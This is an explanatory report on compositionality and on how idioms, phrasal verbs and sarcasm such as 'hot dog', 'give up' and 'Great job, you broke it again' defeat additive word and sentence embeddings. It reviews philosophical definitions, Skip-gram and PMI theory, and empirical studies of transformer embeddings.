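# Idioms, phrasal verbs and sarcasm as limits on additive meaning in language models

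## What it means for the meaning of a phrase to add up

Compositionality is the principle that the meanings of an expression's parts, together with the way the parts combine, determine the meaning of the whole. It is the usual explanation of how people understand new sentences. Anyone who knows the words and grammar of "the kitten sleeps quietly" can work out what it means. Researchers can test a numerical version of this principle in language models, which represent each word as a list of numbers, by checking whether the list for a phrase is close to the sum of the lists for its words. For many ordinary phrases, the sum is a decent approximation.

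Some English expressions mean something other than the sum of their words. *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings* (Guo, Xue and colleagues, 2025), which measures how far the vectors of several models add up, gives three examples: the compound noun "hot dog", the phrasal verb "give up" (a verb with a particle) and the sarcastic remark "Great job, you broke it again". Adding "hot" to "dog" describes an overheated animal rather than a sausage. Adding "up" to "give" combines giving with upward movement but leaves out quitting. The words of the sarcastic remark add up to praise for breaking something and leave out the complaint the speaker is making.

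Guo and colleagues explain all three by saying that their meanings often depend on context rather than on the individual components. This explanation fits the sarcastic remark well but "hot dog" rather badly, since the phrase means a sausage in nearly every context. The three expressions may have little in common except that their meanings don't add up, and to find out we need a more exact idea of what "adding up" means.

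### Three claims of rising strength

The weakest claim is that some function takes the meanings of the parts and their arrangement to the meaning of the whole. Call this determination; it is the principle of compositionality as philosophers usually state it. Mitchell and Lapata (2010), in *Composition in Distributional Models of Semantics*, write it as

p = f(u, v, R)

where u and v are the meanings of two parts, R is the grammatical relation between them and p is the meaning of the phrase. Szabó (2008), in *The Case for Compositionality*, adds that the principle always carries a tacit "that's all" clause: besides the parts and the way they combine, nothing counts. Swapping synonyms is a way to test determination. If "sofa" and "couch" mean the same, then "the sofa is red" and "the couch is red" had better mean the same too, because a function never returns two results for one input.

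A stronger claim is that one general rule serves all phrases of the same form. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality* (2004), last revised in 2025, gives a formal version that goes back to the logician Richard Montague. For two parts a and b it reads

m(F(a, b)) = G(m(a), m(b))

Here m assigns each expression its meaning, F is a grammatical step such as joining a noun phrase to a verb phrase, and G is the corresponding operation on meanings. For example, F joins "Caesar" and "conquered Gaul" into "Caesar conquered Gaul", and G combines the meanings of those two pieces into the meaning of the sentence. G stays the same if "Cicero" replaces "Caesar".

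The strongest claim is that the rule is addition. A phrase shows additive composition when its vector (the list of numbers that represents it) is close to the sum of its parts' vectors, possibly with a weight on each. *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality* (2013) is an influential early statement of this claim, and explains why the vectors for "Russian" and "river" should add up to something near the vector for "Volga River". If vectors can stand for meanings, addition is one kind of general rule, and a general rule is one kind of function. Each claim therefore implies the weaker ones but is not implied by them.

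The parts of a phrase and its grammar can determine its meaning without a general rule for combining them, because Montague's formula lets G be anything, even a long list of cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with Crypto-English, an invented language that has the words and grammar of English, except that "Elephants are grey" and "Julius Caesar conquered Gaul" have swapped meanings, along with any sentences synonymous with them. If English passes the synonym test, so does Crypto-English. Yet nobody could work out from the words and grammar that "Elephants are grey" means that Julius Caesar conquered Gaul.

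Irregularity can also lie in the word meanings. In 1994, Wlodek Zadrozny published a theorem showing that any assignment of meanings can be recast as compositional if the word meanings can be replaced with sufficiently abstract objects (discussed in *Compositionality*, Nefdt and Potts, 2024). Each expression gets a new "meaning", which is a function that returns the old meaning when applied to that expression. The rule of combination then becomes uniform, but all the language's irregularity is in its vocabulary. A general rule is therefore useful only if a word contributes roughly the same thing to each phrase it appears in.

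Elmoznino, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2024), in *A Complexity-Based Theory of Compositionality*, turn this into a measurement. They object that a function which sends the parts of "he kicked the bucket" to an arbitrary meaning is still a function, and so satisfies the usual definition, although most people would deny that the idiom is compositional. Their remedy is to require a simple function. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object: a million alternating zeros and ones has a very short program, a million coin tosses almost certainly does not. For a language whose sentences W have the vectors Z as meanings, their score is

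C = K(Z) / (K(f) + K(Z | W, f))

The score divides the complexity of the whole collection of meanings by the complexity of the function f that turns sentences into vectors plus the number of bits needed to correct f's errors. A rich collection of meanings that a short f reproduces almost without error scores high. An arbitrary idiom adds bits to the denominator, since either f contains a special entry for it or the correction grows. Because f starts from bare symbols, the score also counts the complexity of word meanings, which closes Zadrozny's loophole. The score makes compositionality a matter of degree. Nobody can compute the score exactly, but one can estimate it.

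### Adding vectors, and why word order matters

An embedding is the vector that represents a word, phrase or sentence in a model. Older methods built embeddings by counting how often words occurred together. *Compositional Operators in Distributional Semantics* (Kartsaklis, 2014) gives an example in which the vector for "cat" is (15, 7, 0, 22), because in some body of text "cat" occurred 15 times with "cute", 7 times with "sleep", never with "finance" and 22 times with "milk". Newer models learn the numbers during training, and the individual numbers are harder to interpret.

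Two dimensions are enough to do a sum by hand. Suppose one column counts how often an expression appears near "eat" and the other how often it appears near "bark". The counts are made up, and the last two rows treat the phrase as if it were a single word.

| Expression | Near "eat" | Near "bark" |
|---|---|---|
| hot | 3 | 1 |
| soup | 8 | 0 |
| dog | 1 | 5 |
| hot soup | 6 | 1 |
| hot dog | 9 | 1 |

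Adding "hot" and "soup" column by column gives (11, 1). To compare this with the vector for the phrase, (6, 1), researchers commonly use cosine similarity:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. The result is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The cosine doesn't depend on the vectors' lengths, so it doesn't matter that the sum is longer than the vector for the phrase. For "hot soup" the cosine is 0.997.

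The vectors for "hot" and "dog" add up to (4, 6). The sum's cosine with the vector for "hot dog" is 42 / (7.21 × 9.06), or about 0.64, while its cosine with plain "dog" is 0.92. Weighting the words does not help much, because any mixture with positive weights points somewhere between "hot" and "dog", and "hot dog" lies outside that range. Taking 3.14 times "hot" and subtracting 0.43 times "dog" gives the exact vector, but those weights were chosen to fit this one phrase and are not a general rule for combining words.

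A phrase can be compositional even when adding its word vectors fails to capture its meaning. Kartsaklis uses the example of "dog bites man" and "man bites dog". If "dog" has the vector (1, 5), "bites" has (2, 4) and "man" has (3, 1), both sentences add up to (6, 10), and the cosine between the two sums is exactly 1, although the sentences differ in meaning. Both sentences are still fully compositional, because their words combine by a general rule other than addition. "Bites" contributes a relation between a biter and a bitten, and the grammar assigns the noun before the verb to the first role and the noun after it to the second. The same procedure works for "cat chases mouse".

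Mitchell and Lapata reprint a more elaborate pair of long sentences, from work by Thomas Landauer and colleagues, that share every word. In one, an office worker hit the bottle, meaning he drank; in the other, a manager hits a worker with a bottle. A plain sum of the words is the same for both sentences, so it can't be used to distinguish the idiom from the assault. Mitchell and Lapata also object that averaging produces blends, since a brown cow is not something halfway between brown and cow.

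*The Mechanism of Additive Composition (2015)* accounts for word order while keeping addition, by giving a word a different vector depending on whether it is on the left or right of a two-word phrase. Other proposals abandon addition. One of those Kartsaklis reviews marks "dog" as subject and "man" as object, then multiplies every entry of each vector with every entry of the others. This preserves who bit whom, but at 300 dimensions per vector the three-word sentence would take up more than 19 terabytes.

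An idiom is only one of several possible causes of a low cosine. The sum may have lost the word order or blended meanings it should have narrowed down, or the vectors themselves may be poor. Any experiment that uses failed addition as evidence about idioms has to rule out the other causes.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

The vectors described so far are static, meaning that a word has the same vector wherever it occurs. Current language models work differently. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the text so far. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives the example of "so long and thanks for", after which "all" is likely and "of" is not. The units are actually tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In English most tokens correspond roughly to words, so "hot dog" is normally two tokens.

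Nearly all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network described step by step in Jurafsky and Martin's textbook (2025 draft). Each token starts as an embedding, combined with information about its position in the text, and passes through a stack of 12 to 96 or more layers. At each layer, attention takes a weighted sum of vectors computed from the token and its neighbours, with larger weights for those more relevant to the token, and adds the result to the token's own vector. A small further network then processes that vector and adds its output to it. The token's vector at a given layer is called its hidden state.

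Hidden states vary with context, which is their purpose. In "The chicken didn't cross the road because it was too tired", the word "it" refers to the chicken; change "tired" to "wide" and it refers to the road. A static vector for "it" would be the same in both. In a left-to-right model, the most common design, a token's hidden state can draw only on that token and those before it. The hidden state of "hot" in "hot dog" therefore contains nothing that comes from "dog", and whatever the model encodes about sausages has to appear at "dog" or later. (Some models, such as BERT, also use the text to the right.)

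A transformer's hidden state is the sum of the original embedding and everything the layers have added to it, but this does not mean that the vectors for words add up to the vector for a phrase. What a layer adds depends on the surrounding tokens, through steps that are not themselves addition, so fixed vectors for "hot" and "dog" need not predict the hidden states that the two words produce together. Position also matters, so "dog bites man" and "man bites dog" can receive different hidden states even though they contain the same words. How closely a transformer's phrase vectors still follow a simple sum has to be measured for each model and layer.

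### Sentence meaning and speaker's meaning

All three claims are about "the meaning" of an expression, which is ambiguous when the expression is sarcastic. It could be the sentence meaning, which is what the words mean by the rules of the language, or the speaker's meaning, which is what the speaker intends to convey by saying them. For example, a dinner guest who is asked about the food and replies that the plates were lovely is conveying something about the food while talking only about the plates. Philosophers call this kind of hint a conversational implicature, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists implicatures among the kinds of meaning that are certainly not compositional.

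Ordinary ambiguity already requires a similar distinction. Nefdt and Potts give the sentence "I saw a crane pick up a steel beam". The grammar allows the crane to be either a bird or a machine, and hearers choose the machine because of what they know about birds and beams. Nefdt and Potts write that this choice belongs to pragmatics, the use of language in context, and goes beyond compositionality.

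"Great job, you broke it again" is a more awkward case, because the speaker does not intend any literal reading of the whole sentence. Only "great job" is sarcastic, and the literal "you broke it again" signals the sarcasm. An engineer could say the same sentence sincerely to a colleague whose job is to break prototypes. The words and grammar would be identical, but the speaker would mean the opposite by "great job". Mitchell and Lapata allow for such extra information by including a term K in their formula, p = f(u, v, R, K), to represent whatever knowledge of the language and the world people use to interpret a phrase. Szabó's "that's all" clause excludes this knowledge.

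It is not always clear which of the three claims, if any, each kind of expression violates. The function can include a special entry for "hot dog" meaning the sausage, but the same two words in the same order can also describe an overheated dog, and it is not obvious how a single function should handle both. For "give up", much depends on whether "up" has a sense here that it also brings to other verbs, in which case a general rule might still work, or whether speakers have to learn the combination whole. Sarcasm may not violate any of the claims, since the sentence meaning of a sarcastic remark can be perfectly regular.

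## How adding word vectors works and where it fails

"Hot dog", "give up" and the sarcastic "great job" are all counterexamples to the claim about addition, the strongest of the three. Nobody designed word vectors to be added, so it is less obvious why that claim should hold for any phrase. Additivity is a by-product of training, and the derivation that explains it also predicts how it fails for "hot dog".

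### Why a sum behaves like "and"

Tomas Mikolov and colleagues at Google gave the explanation in 2013, in *Distributed Representations of Words and Phrases and their Compositionality*. Their model, Skip-gram, is the one behind the widely used word2vec vectors. It goes through a large body of text and, from each word, predicts the words a few places to either side. Each word has two vectors: v, for when the model predicts from it, and u, for when it is a candidate neighbour. The probability of the neighbour c given the word w is

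p(c | w) = exp(u_c · v_w) / Z_w

The dot is the one in the numerator of cosine similarity, and Z_w is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Training adjusts the vectors until the predictions fit the text as well as possible. Taking logarithms gives

u_c · v_w = log p(c | w) + log Z_w

Since Z_w is the same for every neighbour, a word's vector encodes the log-probabilities of its neighbours, apart from a constant. Adding the vectors of two words a and b then gives

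u_c · (v_a + v_b) = log p(c | a) + log p(c | b) + constant

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying the original numbers, so the sum of the vectors for words a and b behaves like the vector of an imaginary word whose neighbours c occur in proportion to p(c | a) × p(c | b). Mikolov and colleagues liken this product to AND, because a neighbour gets a high probability only if it is likely to appear near both words.

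Suppose only four words ever occur as neighbours. The numbers below are invented. The fourth column multiplies the second by the third and rescales the results to add up to 1. The last column shows what one would find by counting the neighbours of the phrase itself.

| Neighbour | Near "Russian" | Near "river" | Product, rescaled | Near "Volga River" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volgograd | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
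| ballet | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| canoe | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| piano | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

"Ballet" is common near "Russian" and "canoe" near "river", but only "Volgograd", a city on the Volga, is common near both. Multiplying the two words' context distributions therefore favours "Volgograd" and comes close to the real distribution. The result is rougher with actual vectors. In the 2013 experiments, the nearest vector to "Russian" plus "river" was "Moscow", and "Volga River" came second. Words found near "Moscow" are also common near both "Russian" and "river", and the sum doesn't record that the answer should be a river.

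Now the same calculation for "hot dog":

| Neighbour | Near "hot" | Near "dog" | Product, rescaled | Near "hot dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mustard | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| leash | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| summer | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| thirsty | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The product fits a thirsty dog in summer better than it fits the food. "Mustard" is rare near each word separately, and multiplying two small shares makes a smaller one, so "mustard" ends up with 0.05 instead of 0.70. Positive weights on the two words do not help either, since "thirsty" has a larger share than "mustard" in both columns. The error is milder in real text because every sentence about hot dogs also contains "hot" and "dog", which moves both words' vectors slightly towards "mustard".

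### What the sum leaves out

Products of raw probabilities favour words such as "the", which are likely next to almost anything. Pointwise mutual information, or PMI, removes this advantage by comparing how often two words occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

PMI(w, c) = log [ p(w, c) / (p(w) p(c)) ]

The common version of Skip-gram learns by negative sampling, in which it distinguishes a word's real neighbours from randomly drawn words. *Analogies Explained* (Allen and Hospedales, 2019) starts from Omer Levy and Yoav Goldberg's finding that, after ideal training, the dot product of a neighbour's vector and a word's vector, u_c · v_w, equals their pointwise mutual information, PMI(w, c), minus a constant. Adding word vectors therefore adds the words' PMI values for each neighbour.

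For PMI values there is an exact account of the error. Paperno and Baroni (2016), in *When the Whole Is Less Than the Sum of Its Parts*, prove that for a phrase ab and a neighbour c

PMI(ab, c) = PMI(a, c) + PMI(b, c) + [PMI(ab | c) − PMI(ab)]

The first two terms on the right are the sum, and the bracket is a correction. PMI(ab) measures how strongly a and b are associated as a phrase in general, and PMI(ab | c) measures how strongly they are associated in the context of c. Addition is exact when c doesn't change the strength of that association.

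If the four neighbours in the example are equally common, "mustard" has a PMI of −0.92 with "hot", −0.92 with "dog" and +1.03 with "hot dog". The correction is 2.86, so "hot" and "dog" are about 17 times as strongly associated near "mustard" as they are in general.

Adding the associations of two words usually overestimates the association of the phrase they form. Paperno and Baroni tested the formula on thousands of frequent adjective–noun phrases from 2.8 billion words of English, with 872 common nouns as neighbours. Among positive associations, the average PMI between phrase and neighbour was 0.80, while the adjective and the noun averaged 0.55 and 0.63, which add up to 1.18. For over 92% of the phrases, the sum was too high on average. One reason is that the two words often share a topic. "Logical" and "operator" both go with "calculus", so adding them counts that topic twice. Each word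 also narrows down the other. "Operator" and "logical" can each turn up near "automobile", but "logical operator" hardly ever does. Giving each word a weight corrected much of this, cutting the mean squared error from 0.71 to 0.32. But the weighted version still had an error of 3.01 on the 40,000 phrase–neighbour pairs whose PMI most exceeded the sum, which is where "hot dog" with "mustard" would belong.

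Allen and Hospedales arrive at the same correction for any set of words that occur near each other. They add a second error term for the difference between the neighbours of the set and those of the word or phrase it should add up to. For "hot dog" this second term is probably small, because "hot" and "dog" usually refer to the sausage when they occur close together in English, so the pair and the phrase have similar neighbours. The error comes mainly from treating the two words as independent. They also point out that the errors can cancel, so a sum can land near a vector with a different meaning.

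All this describes ideal vectors. *Revisiting Additive Compositionality* (Naito, Yokoi and colleagues, 2021) found that the dot products of trained vectors differ from PMI by more than earlier theories had allowed. Subtracting the frequency-weighted average word vector removes much of the discrepancy and makes sums more accurate. The paper also tested sums that ought to work, such as "Thailand" plus "capital" for "Bangkok", and scored each by the reciprocal of the right answer's rank: 1 for first place, 0.5 for second and so on. For Skip-gram vectors, the subtraction raised the average score from 0.028 to 0.071. The best average for any model was 0.078, which means the right word came first in at most 8% of cases. A sum that fails to retrieve "hot dog" is therefore weak evidence about idioms, because most sums that ought to work also fail.

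### Storing the phrase instead

Mikolov and colleagues knew that addition fails for what they called idiomatic phrases, although their own examples are names. "Boston Globe" is a newspaper and not a globe. Their remedy was to find pairs of words that stick together and treat each pair as one token with a vector of its own. They scored each pair by

score(a, b) = (count(ab) − δ) / (count(a) × count(b))

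and merged the pairs above a threshold, with δ there to keep out pairs of very rare words. Repeating the procedure two to four times with lower thresholds produced longer units such as "New York Times", while "this is" stayed as two words. Trained on 33 billion words, the resulting vectors solved 72% of a set of analogies such as "Montreal" to "Montreal Canadiens" as "Toronto" to "Toronto Maple Leafs".

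Treating "hot dog" as a single token lets the model associate the phrase with mustard. But the method merges words that often occur together, whether or not the phrase is idiomatic. The sum could match "Volga River" only because that phrase had also been merged and so had its own vector. Each merged phrase's vector is learned separately from those of other words, so a rare phrase gets a poor one. And once "hot dog" is a single token, it gets the food's vector even when it refers to an overheated dog.

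Hashimoto and Tsuruoka (2016), in *Adaptive Joint Learning of Compositional and Non-Compositional Phrase Embeddings*, avoid the choice between building and storing by doing both. Each phrase p gets a vector c(p), composed from its words, and a vector n(p), stored for the phrase as a unit, and the model mixes them:

v(p) = α(p) c(p) + (1 − α(p)) n(p)

The score α(p) lies between 0 and 1 and measures how compositional the phrase is. The model computes it from the words themselves, the frequency of the phrase and its PMI. It learns α and the vectors together, without idiom labels, by training to distinguish real combinations of subject, verb and object ("importer make payment") from altered ones ("importer eat payment"). Each verb is a matrix that transforms the vector of its object, so the composed vector is not a sum.

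Every compositionality score starts at 0.5. After training on the British National Corpus, the score for "buy car" had risen to 0.78 and the score for "bear fruit" had fallen to 0.15. In vectors trained on Wikipedia, the nearest neighbours of "catch eye" with composition alone include "catch ear", "catch heart" and "catch e-mail". With the mixture, they are "catch attention", "grab attention" and "make impression". On 765 verb–object pairs, the scores had a rank correlation of 0.55 with human ratings of compositionality, compared with 0.72 for the agreement among people.

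The model tends to make errors with verbs such as "make" and "have", which occur in so many set phrases that it gives low scores even to their literal uses. "Make noise" got 0.37, although people gave it the highest possible rating. Hashimoto and Tsuruoka also remark that with nearly unlimited data α would fall towards zero for every phrase, because a stored vector can always fit the data better. On this account, composition is useful because data are scarce, and how much a model should rely on stored phrase vectors depends on how much text there is.

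Each phrase still has one score wherever it occurs, so the model assigns "bear fruit" its idiomatic vector even when the phrase literally describes a tree. For the same reason, the method cannot represent sarcasm. Most people who write "great job" mean it, so a stored vector for the phrase would represent praise even when the writer is being sarcastic.

### Comparing a phrase with its surroundings

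Gong, Bhat and Viswanath (2016), in *Geometry of Compositionality*, proposed a test that is applied to each occurrence of a phrase separately. It assumes that a literal phrase fits the topic of its sentence and an idiom tends not to. "Cutting edge" fits well with "sharp", "side" and "tool", and badly with "film" and "productions".

To measure the fit, the test applies principal component analysis to the vectors of the content words in the sentence, usually 10 to 20 of them. This finds the directions along which the vectors vary most. About three are enough, and they span a subspace, the equivalent of a plane through the origin in a space of 200 dimensions. The test then projects the vector of the phrase onto the subspace by finding the nearest point in it. The compositionality score is the cosine between the phrase's vector and its projection. A phrase counts as non-compositional if its score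 is below a threshold, which Gong and colleagues set with labelled examples.

On 104 English phrases that can be literal or idiomatic, the best version was right 86% of the time. Accuracy was still 80 to 83% when simple averages replaced the subspace and the phrase, so comparing the phrase with its context matters more than how they are represented.

A variant is meant to flag idiomatic words within compounds and phrasal verbs. It did well on the first words of 90 English compounds, with a precision of 78% (the share of flagged words that were idiomatic) and a recall of 91% (the share of idiomatic words that it flagged). It was much weaker on 160 verb-particle combinations. It flagged every idiomatic particle, but 46% of the particles it flagged were literal, and its precision for verbs was only 31%. A particle such as "up" occurs with every topic, so comparing it with the subspace may not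 reveal much about whether it is idiomatic.

Gong and colleagues treat sarcasm as another case of a word clashing with its context. For example, "nice" clashes with "attacks" in a complaint that it is "so nice" how an animal rescue video can set off racist attacks. They scored six words often used sarcastically on Twitter, including "love", "nice" and "yeah". The scores of sarcastic and sincere uses overlapped heavily, and a simple threshold classified between 61% ("yeah") and 79% ("always") of uses correctly.

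They also ran a larger test on 3,020 Reddit comments labelled for irony. A classifier whose only features were the lowest scores of the adjectives and adverbs found 98% of the ironic comments (its recall). Its combined measure of precision and recall was 0.43, compared with 0.38 for an earlier system with over 50,000 features. But its precision was 0.28, so almost three in four of the comments it flagged were not ironic. Other choices of words lowered recall to as little as 0.75, while precision stayed between 0.28 and 0.29. An informative score ought to become more precise when it flags fewer comments, but this one behaves much like a rule that calls nearly everything ironic.

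No threshold would solve the underlying problem, because the test scores only the sentence. "Great job, you broke it again" gets the same score whether the speaker is annoyed or sincere. You can usually tell from nearby words whether "cutting edge" is literal or idiomatic, but the information needed to recognize sarcasm may not be in the sentence.

### How far newer embeddings add up

Skip-gram's training objective makes adding word vectors work, but transformers have many non-additive steps and could easily have lost this property. *How do Transformer Embeddings Represent Compositions?* (Nagar, Rawal and colleagues, 2025) tested for it in commercial embedding models, using 8,956 compounds such as "bookstore", "hamstring" and "hotdog". The sum of the two word vectors had an average cosine similarity of 0.85 with the compound's vector for the Google and Mistral models, and 0.61 for OpenAI's.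 A regression fitted to the data reached 0.92, 0.91 and 0.77 respectively, so plain addition did only a little worse.

BERT, an older transformer, scored 0.89, higher than any of them, but this means almost nothing because its vectors all point in similar directions. Two unrelated compounds had cosines nearly as high, so a raw cosine can't be interpreted without a baseline.

Nagar and colleagues also invented 10,000 compounds, such as "zoodough", and found that sums predicted their vectors just as well as those of real compounds (0.86 against 0.85 with the Mistral model). They conclude that compositionality comes from the architecture and not from the training data. That does not follow, because the models were trained in both cases. Separating the effects of architecture and training would take an untrained model. The result does raise doubt about the high averages, because "zoodough" has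 no conventional meaning for its vector to capture. If real compounds are no further from their sums than invented ones, the vectors may mostly reflect which pieces a compound contains, even when its meaning differs from theirs.

Guo and colleagues, whose three examples opened this discussion, also ran a broader test on whole sentences. They used 2,458 sentences from dialogues with virtual assistants, which annotators had labeled with concepts from a list of 47. For example, a request for an adventure film at a certain cinema in Newark has the labels "location", "theater name" and "genre". The researchers embedded the sentences with SBERT (a small transformer for sentence embeddings), an OpenAI model they call GPT, and Llama 2, a general language model from 2023.

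Guo and colleagues first tested whether the labels and embeddings are related. They used canonical correlation analysis, which weights the 47 labels and the embedding's dimensions so that the two weighted totals correlate as strongly as possible across sentences. With so many weights to choose, some correlation appears by chance, so the researchers repeated the analysis 100 times with the labels shuffled among the sentences. For SBERT and GPT, the real labels gave significantly higher correlations than the shuffled ones. They skipped Llama here because its vectors are too long.

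The second step tests addition. The sentences contain 90 different combinations of labels, and Guo and colleagues averaged the embeddings within each combination. They then left out one combination at a time and solved

A X = U

for the rest. A records which labels each combination has, U holds the average embeddings, and the solution X contains one vector per label. Adding up the vectors for "location", "theater name" and "genre" gives a prediction for the combination left out. They compared it with the true average by cosine, and also checked whether the true average was among the five embeddings nearest to the prediction.

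In the table below, the gap is the real cosine minus the shuffled one. The next column divides the gap by its largest possible value, a measure Guo and colleagues use in their appendix. The values for GPT and Llama in that column were calculated for this report from the published cosines.

| Embedding | Real cosine | Shuffled cosine | Gap | Share of possible gap | True average in nearest five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
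| SBERT, last layer | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.29 | 0.56 | 59% |
| SBERT, layer before last | 0.94 | 0.83 | 0.11 | 0.66 | 62% |
| GPT | 0.78 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.56 | 57% |
| Llama | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.65 | 52% |

With shuffled labels, the true average was among the nearest five only 4 to 5% of the time, so the additive structure is real in every model. Which model has the most of it depends on the measure. Llama has the highest cosine at the last layer and the largest share of the possible gap, but also the smallest gap and the worst retrieval.

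Guo and colleagues ran the same reconstruction on other kinds of data. The cosine was 0.97 for users of a film-rating site, with gender and age group as the labels. It was only 0.44 for word2vec vectors of 278 words built from roots and suffixes, such as "weightily" from "weight", "y" and "ly". These were single words, so the result doesn't show how well word2vec handles phrases. The word2vec cosine was higher than in every shuffled run, though Guo and colleagues concede that much of the information in the vectors remains unexplained.

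Two of their conclusions are about where additive structure develops, and their tables support neither very well. The first is that it builds up through the layers of SBERT and drops abruptly at the last. The raw cosine does drop there, from 0.94 to 0.78, but the shuffled cosine drops much further, from 0.83 to 0.49, so the gap between them more than doubles. The main change at the last layer is that the embeddings spread out, which lowers both cosines. Any loss of additive structure is modest and depends on the measure. The gap falls from 0.66 to 0.56 as a share of its possible maximum, and retrieval falls by three percentage points.

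Guo and colleagues' second conclusion is that additive structure increases steadily during training, but their tables fit a different account, in which it appears early and then stays about level. They followed MultiBERT, a retraining of BERT with saved intermediate versions, from 0 to 2 million steps. Before training, the real and shuffled cosines were both 0.988. The real cosine's advantage peaked at 14% by 20,000 steps, then shrank to 11% at 100,000 steps and 5% at 2 million. As a share of the possible gap, the advantage stayed between 0.46 and 0.52 after the first 20,000 steps. The steady rise they report is in the raw cosine, and the shuffled cosine rose with it.

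In the retrieval test, the untrained network already placed the true average among the nearest five 44% of the time, the same rate as after a million training steps. A network with random weights has learned nothing about cinemas, but it still produces different vectors for different words, and requests with the same labels tend to share words. Some of the apparent composition of concepts in this test may therefore be due to shared vocabulary.

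A more basic problem is that the experiment adds up annotators' labels, not the words of the sentence, which limits its value as evidence about idioms or sarcasm. Averaging about 27 sentences for each combination of labels would also obscure an unusual phrase in any one of them. The data include no set of idioms, phrasal verbs or sarcastic remarks. Guo and colleagues cite their three examples as limits on addition, but they do not measure how far any of them departs from a sum. They measure the part of each embedding that the labels fail to reproduce, and suggest that it may point to context-dependent meaning. They also list other explanations, such as missing or badly defined labels. For example, the name of a cinema can reveal its town, and that alone would make the sum inaccurate.

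## Whether idioms break the principle of compositionality

The principle of compositionality allows any function from the meanings of the parts to the meaning of the whole, so an idiom can obey it even if its meaning is not the sum of its words' meanings. But many philosophers and linguists have thought that idioms violate this principle too. On their view, the meanings of "kick" and "bucket" have nothing to do with dying, so replacing addition with a better rule would not help.

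### The argument from synonyms

The usual argument relies on the synonym test, as in the example of "sofa" and "couch". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Compositionality in Language* applies this test to "kick the bucket". Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. If a function determines the meaning of every phrase from its grammar and the meanings of its words, then replacing a word with a synonym never changes what a phrase means.
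2. "Bucket" and "pail" are synonyms.
3. "Kick the bucket" and "kick the pail" have the same grammar.
4. "Kick the bucket" can mean die.
5. "Kick the pail" cannot mean die.

It follows that no such function exists for English.

One could reject step 2, since a pail may not be quite the same thing as a bucket, but this would do little to support compositionality. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that any unambiguous language without synonyms passes the test, even if it assigns meanings at random. Another version of the argument doesn't need "pail". "Kick the bucket" has both a literal and an idiomatic meaning, and a function can't return two results for one input.

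Both versions assume that the idiom has the same grammar as the literal phrase. The best-known reply denies this.

### Giving the idiom its own analysis

The logician Westerståhl (1999), in *On the Compositionality of Idioms*, begins by objecting to the question. Compositionality is a property of a semantics, meaning an assignment of meanings to all the expressions of a language, so it makes no sense to ask whether a single phrase has it. For "kick the dog", Montague's formula becomes

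m(kick the dog) = G(m(kick), m(the dog))

where G is the usual way of combining a verb with its object. Applying G to "kick" and "the bucket" does not give dying. However, the principle only requires that some function gives the right meanings, and that function need not be G.

This doesn't answer the argument from synonyms, since any function of meanings has to treat "the bucket" and "the pail" alike. Westerståhl answers it by attaching meanings to grammatical analyses instead of strings of words. We need this anyway for ordinary ambiguity. "Large horse painting" can mean a painting of a large horse or a large painting of a horse, and nobody considers this a counterexample to compositionality, because the grammar builds the string in two ways. If the grammar also builds "kick the bucket" in two ways, step 3 is false for the idiomatic analysis.

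The ordinary rules already supply both analyses of "large horse painting". For the idiom, we have to add one, which could look like cheating. Suppose a phrase in a language with a compositional semantics acquires an idiomatic meaning. Westerståhl asks whether and how we can extend the grammar and the semantics to cover it while preserving compositionality.

His simplest solution adds a single item to the vocabulary. Take "John kicked the bucket". Let NP be the rule that joins an article to a noun, VP the rule that joins a verb to its object, and S the rule that joins a subject to a verb phrase and puts the verb in the past tense. The literal analysis is

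S(John, VP(kick, NP(the, bucket)))

The new item is kick-the-bucket. It looks just like the phrase, but it is an atom, which means that it has no parts. The rules stay the same. S works on strings, so it handles "kick the bucket" in the same way whether the string comes from VP or straight from the vocabulary. It also puts the atom in the past tense, so "kicked the bucket" doesn't need an entry of its own. The sentence now has another analysis:

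S(John, kick-the-bucket)

We still have to give the atom a meaning. If the language has an exact paraphrase, such as "die", a sentence with the atom means the same as that sentence with "die" in its place. Under the new analysis, the sentence about John therefore means that he died. Westerståhl concedes that "die" is not quite exact, since people can be dying for five days but not kicking the bucket for five days. When there is no paraphrase, we can assign the atom a meaning directly, as long as it is of the right type for a verb phrase.

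Westerståhl proves that the extended semantics is compositional and combines meanings by the same operations as before. The argument from synonyms no longer applies, because "bucket" is not a separate word in the atom, just as "car" is not a separate word in "carpet", so it cannot be replaced with "pail".

### The problem of overgeneration

Many linguists think idioms have internal structure. If they do, a compositional account extended to cover idioms has to avoid overgeneration (producing idiomatic readings that don't exist).

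Westerståhl gives "kick the bucket" some structure by copying the VP rule. The copy builds the same strings but has its own meaning operation, which returns dying if its inputs are the meanings of "kick" and "the bucket", and the usual result otherwise. "John lifted the bucket" therefore keeps its ordinary meaning even when the copy builds it. But "John kicked the pail" now has a reading on which John died, because "pail" supplies the same input as "bucket". English has no such reading, so the argument from synonyms applies here too.

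Westerståhl avoids the false prediction by allowing some grammatical analyses to have no meaning. His synonym test compares only phrases that both have meanings, so we can declare the idiomatic "kick the pail" meaningless without violating it. He shows that such exclusions always preserve compositionality, provided that every part of a meaningful phrase keeps its meaning. But "pail" and "bucket" have identical meanings, so we have to look at the words themselves to exclude one and keep the other. This moves the irregularity from the meaning function to the list of analyses that have meanings.

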